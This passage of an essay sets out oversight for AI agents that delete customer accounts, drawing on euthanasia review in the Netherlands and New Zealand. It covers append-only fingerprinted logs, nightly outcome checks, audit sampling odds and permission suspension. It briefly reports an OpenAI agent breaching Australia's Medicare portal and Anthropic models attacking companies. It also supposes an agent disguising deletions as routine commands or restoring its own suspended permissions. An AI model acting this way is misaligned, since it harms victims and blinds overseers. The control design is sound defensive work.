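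Review deters breaches only if they are reasonably likely to be detected and reviewers are willing to trigger the penalty. New Zealand's health ministry complains that the country's assisted-dying law treats all breaches alike and doesn't make clear which are crimes. If the only available consequence is a criminal case, a committee may hesitate to fault a doctor for a carelessly completed form, and doctors may hesitate to report their mistakes. Minor breaches need a milder response, such as extra training.

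Penalties can influence the company and the employees who set up an AI agent, but the agent itself will act differently only if someone changes its instructions, permissions or training. Finding a fault is therefore useful only if the reviewer can make one of those changes or get someone else to make it.

### Three months before the government heard

Information Age reported in November 2026 that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

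The owner of a system who knows about a breach can close the gap, search for other intrusions and warn the people affected. For about three months, the Australian government could do these things only if it discovered the breach itself. A company that keeps the only record of its agent's actions decides when the victims find out, much as a Dutch doctor decides whether to report a death.

Companies sometimes need time to find out what happened. In July, Anthropic published an explanation of its models' attacks on real companies, and it had to withdraw that explanation in September. But within a day or two, a company can send a first notice reporting which system the agent entered, when, and what it read or changed, and leave the explanation for later.

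### A log outside the agent's reach

The hosting company's harness should write the record without relying on the agent's summary. Before running a deletion, it records the customer's message, the exact command, the approval and the time, and afterwards it adds the result. If it can't write the first entry, it doesn't run the command. The log is on a separate server that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones, and the agent has no credentials for it.

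Numbering the log entries makes it easy to see when one is missing. The harness can also give each entry a fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. An intruder who controls the log server could recalculate them all, so the company should send the latest fingerprint to an outside party every day.

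None of this helps if the log doesn't record a deletion as a deletion. An agent might empty a customer's folders with an ordinary command described as "free up disk space", and a search of the log for deletions would find nothing. This is the labeling problem from the Dutch survey, and the company can address it as the Dutch researchers do, by starting from the outcomes. Each night a separate program lists the accounts that existed yesterday and are gone or empty today, then looks for an approved deletion for each one. The company can check every account, whereas the researchers can only sample deaths and ask doctors about them.

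The log must also contain enough for someone to judge the decision. Once account 4471 and its backups are gone, an auditor can't look up whether the shop had orders. A note reading "approved, deleted, no errors" would leave the auditor no better informed than New Zealand's committee. The company should keep a copy of the screen the employee saw, including the date of the last order, for perhaps a year, but it doesn't need to keep the customer's files.

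### Auditing 5% of deletions

After the earlier checks and the seven-day hold, about one of the roughly 980 deletions completed each month is still a mistake. If an auditor examines a random 5% of them, or 49, and always recognizes a mistake, the chance of finding that one is 5%. Over a year with twelve such mistakes, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, and the audit can't restore a shop that has already been deleted.

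Random audits are much better at catching a fault that repeats. If an update causes the agent to confuse accounts with similar names, wrong deletions increase quickly.

| Wrong deletions in a month | Chance that a 5% audit finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Even if all 49 audited deletions are correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, or nearly 60 wrong deletions a month. A full year of clean audits would lower that limit to about five a month.

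The company can improve its chances of finding mistakes by choosing some files deliberately, as the RTE does with psychiatric cases. Suppose accounts with a login or payment in the month before the request make up a tenth of all deletions but half the mistakes. If the auditor examines 49 of those 98 accounts, the chance of finding the month's one mistake rises from 5% to 25%. Some of the sample should remain random, because a targeted audit finds only the kinds of mistakes that someone has thought of.

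Complaints will probably reveal more than either kind of audit because a shop owner, unlike a patient who has died by mistake, can complain. On the earlier assumption, half of the owners who haven't yet noticed a mistake notice it each week. The company should investigate every complaint as a possible fault in the procedure, even after it has compensated the customer. Audits are most useful for harm that customers can't see, such as records sent to the wrong company.

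### Letting reviewers suspend permissions

A Dutch review committee that finds a breach can't stop the doctor from performing another euthanasia the next day. That decision is up to the inspectorate, the disciplinary boards and the courts. This limit is reasonable for doctors, because a suspension can ruin a career and leave patients without help, and most doctors perform few euthanasias a year. But the committee takes 37 days on average to reach a judgment, and an agent that makes one wrong deletion a day would make 37 in that time.

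The hosting company's reviewers should therefore be able to suspend a permission as soon as they find a serious mistake, before they know its cause. Suppose the nightly comparison shows that an account the agent deleted as empty had contained a mailbox. The reviewer suspends the agent's permission to delete empty accounts on its own, and employees handle those requests instead. That gives them about 30 more requests per working day, or two and a half hours of work at five minutes each. If the alarm was false, the company has lost some staff time and a few customers have waited longer.

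Software can also trigger a suspension, for example when deletions in one hour exceed three times the usual number. Only a person who has seen what went wrong and what has changed since should be able to lift it. Otherwise the agent, or an intruder using it, could restore the agent's permissions.

*Mortier* also suggests who shouldn't review the actions. The employee who approved a deletion shouldn't audit it, and neither should a manager whose bonus depends on how quickly the team closes accounts. An AI model can help read the logs if it didn't approve the deletions. If a company is too small for a separate audit team, an outside firm could read the 49 files each month, which would take about one day at ten minutes per file.
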